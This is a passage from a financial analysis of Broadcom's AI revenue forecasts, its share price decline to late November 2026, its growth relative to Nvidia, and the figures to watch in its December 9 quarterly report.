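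The much larger outlook for 2027 and 2028 probably failed to lift the shares because $115 billion was barely more than the doubling Tan had described in June, and still far below what analysts got by multiplying gigawatts by dollars per gigawatt. Investors may also have doubted that the data centers, or the labs' money, would be ready in time for the $230 billion. The immediate complaint was that Broadcom had forecast $34.8 billion of total revenue for the next quarter, while analysts expected $35.03 billion, but a difference of less than 1 percent doesn't explain the shares' response.

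### The share price in December

Broadcom's shares closed at $327.08 on November 30, 32 percent below their June high of $481.57 and about 6 percent below where they began the year.

Analysts remain much more optimistic than the market. Bannon (2026), in *Broadcom Inc. (NASDAQ:AVGO) Stock Has Consensus Price Target of $529.17*, found that 39 of 42 firms recommended buying the shares in late October. Since then, Goldman Sachs has cut its 12-month target from $540 to $460 and UBS has cut its target from $470 to $425, according to EconoTimes, though both still recommend buying. Even the UBS target is 30 percent above the November 30 price.

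Broadcom's adjusted earnings were $3.32 a share in the quarter to August 2. Its shares cost about 25 times that figure annualized, but only 11 times the $30 a share that Tan expects for fiscal 2028. That would be a low price for a company whose profits were about to more than double, so investors seem to doubt either that Broadcom will earn $30 a share or that it can keep earning that much afterward. Those doubts may have little to do with whether AI chip revenue reaches $100 billion in fiscal 2027.

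### How Broadcom compares with Nvidia

Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Revenue Climbs 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%* (2026). That is slightly more than Broadcom expects from AI in all of fiscal 2027. Nvidia's revenue grew by about $19 billion from the previous quarter, almost as much as the total AI revenue Broadcom forecast for its own latest quarter.

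Broadcom is catching up with Nvidia from a much smaller base. Its guidance of $21.7 billion equals about 20 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion of data center revenue, up from about 13 percent a year earlier. Broadcom could reach $115 billion without taking much more of the market. Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the quarter to January, or $520 billion a year at that rate, and $115 billion would be 22 percent of that. This makes Broadcom's forecast look less extraordinary, though both companies depend on the same boom in spending.

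### What to look for on December 9

Broadcom will report its fourth-quarter results after the US market closes and hold its call at 5 p.m. Eastern time. AI revenue will be a better guide to whether Broadcom is on course than total revenue, which also depends on the company's other businesses. In the third quarter, AI revenue was $0.7 billion above guidance, but total revenue was only $0.2 billion above because software and non-AI chips fell short.

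The guidance for the quarter to January 31, 2027 matters even more, because it covers the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Guidance of $23 billion in AI revenue would put Broadcom on the steady path to $100 billion, and $24.2 billion would put it on the path to $115 billion. If the guidance is below $21.7 billion, meeting the forecast would depend heavily on deliveries late in the year.

A lower forecast would be a bad sign, as would confirmation from Tan that Google has cut its TPU orders without another customer taking the chips. The absence of a new forecast would not be a bad sign in itself, because Thuener said in September that Broadcom does not intend to update its outlook for 2027 and 2028 every quarter.

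Tan could also give a new backlog figure, as he did a year ago. The $73 billion he reported then covered 18 months and was about two-thirds of the AI revenue Broadcom now seems likely to record in that period. Broadcom's outlook implies roughly $200 billion of AI revenue in the 18 months from November 2026, so a similar proportion would be a backlog of about $140 billion. Customers now order earlier than they did in 2025, so a backlog well below that would suggest that some of the plans Tan described in September have not become orders.
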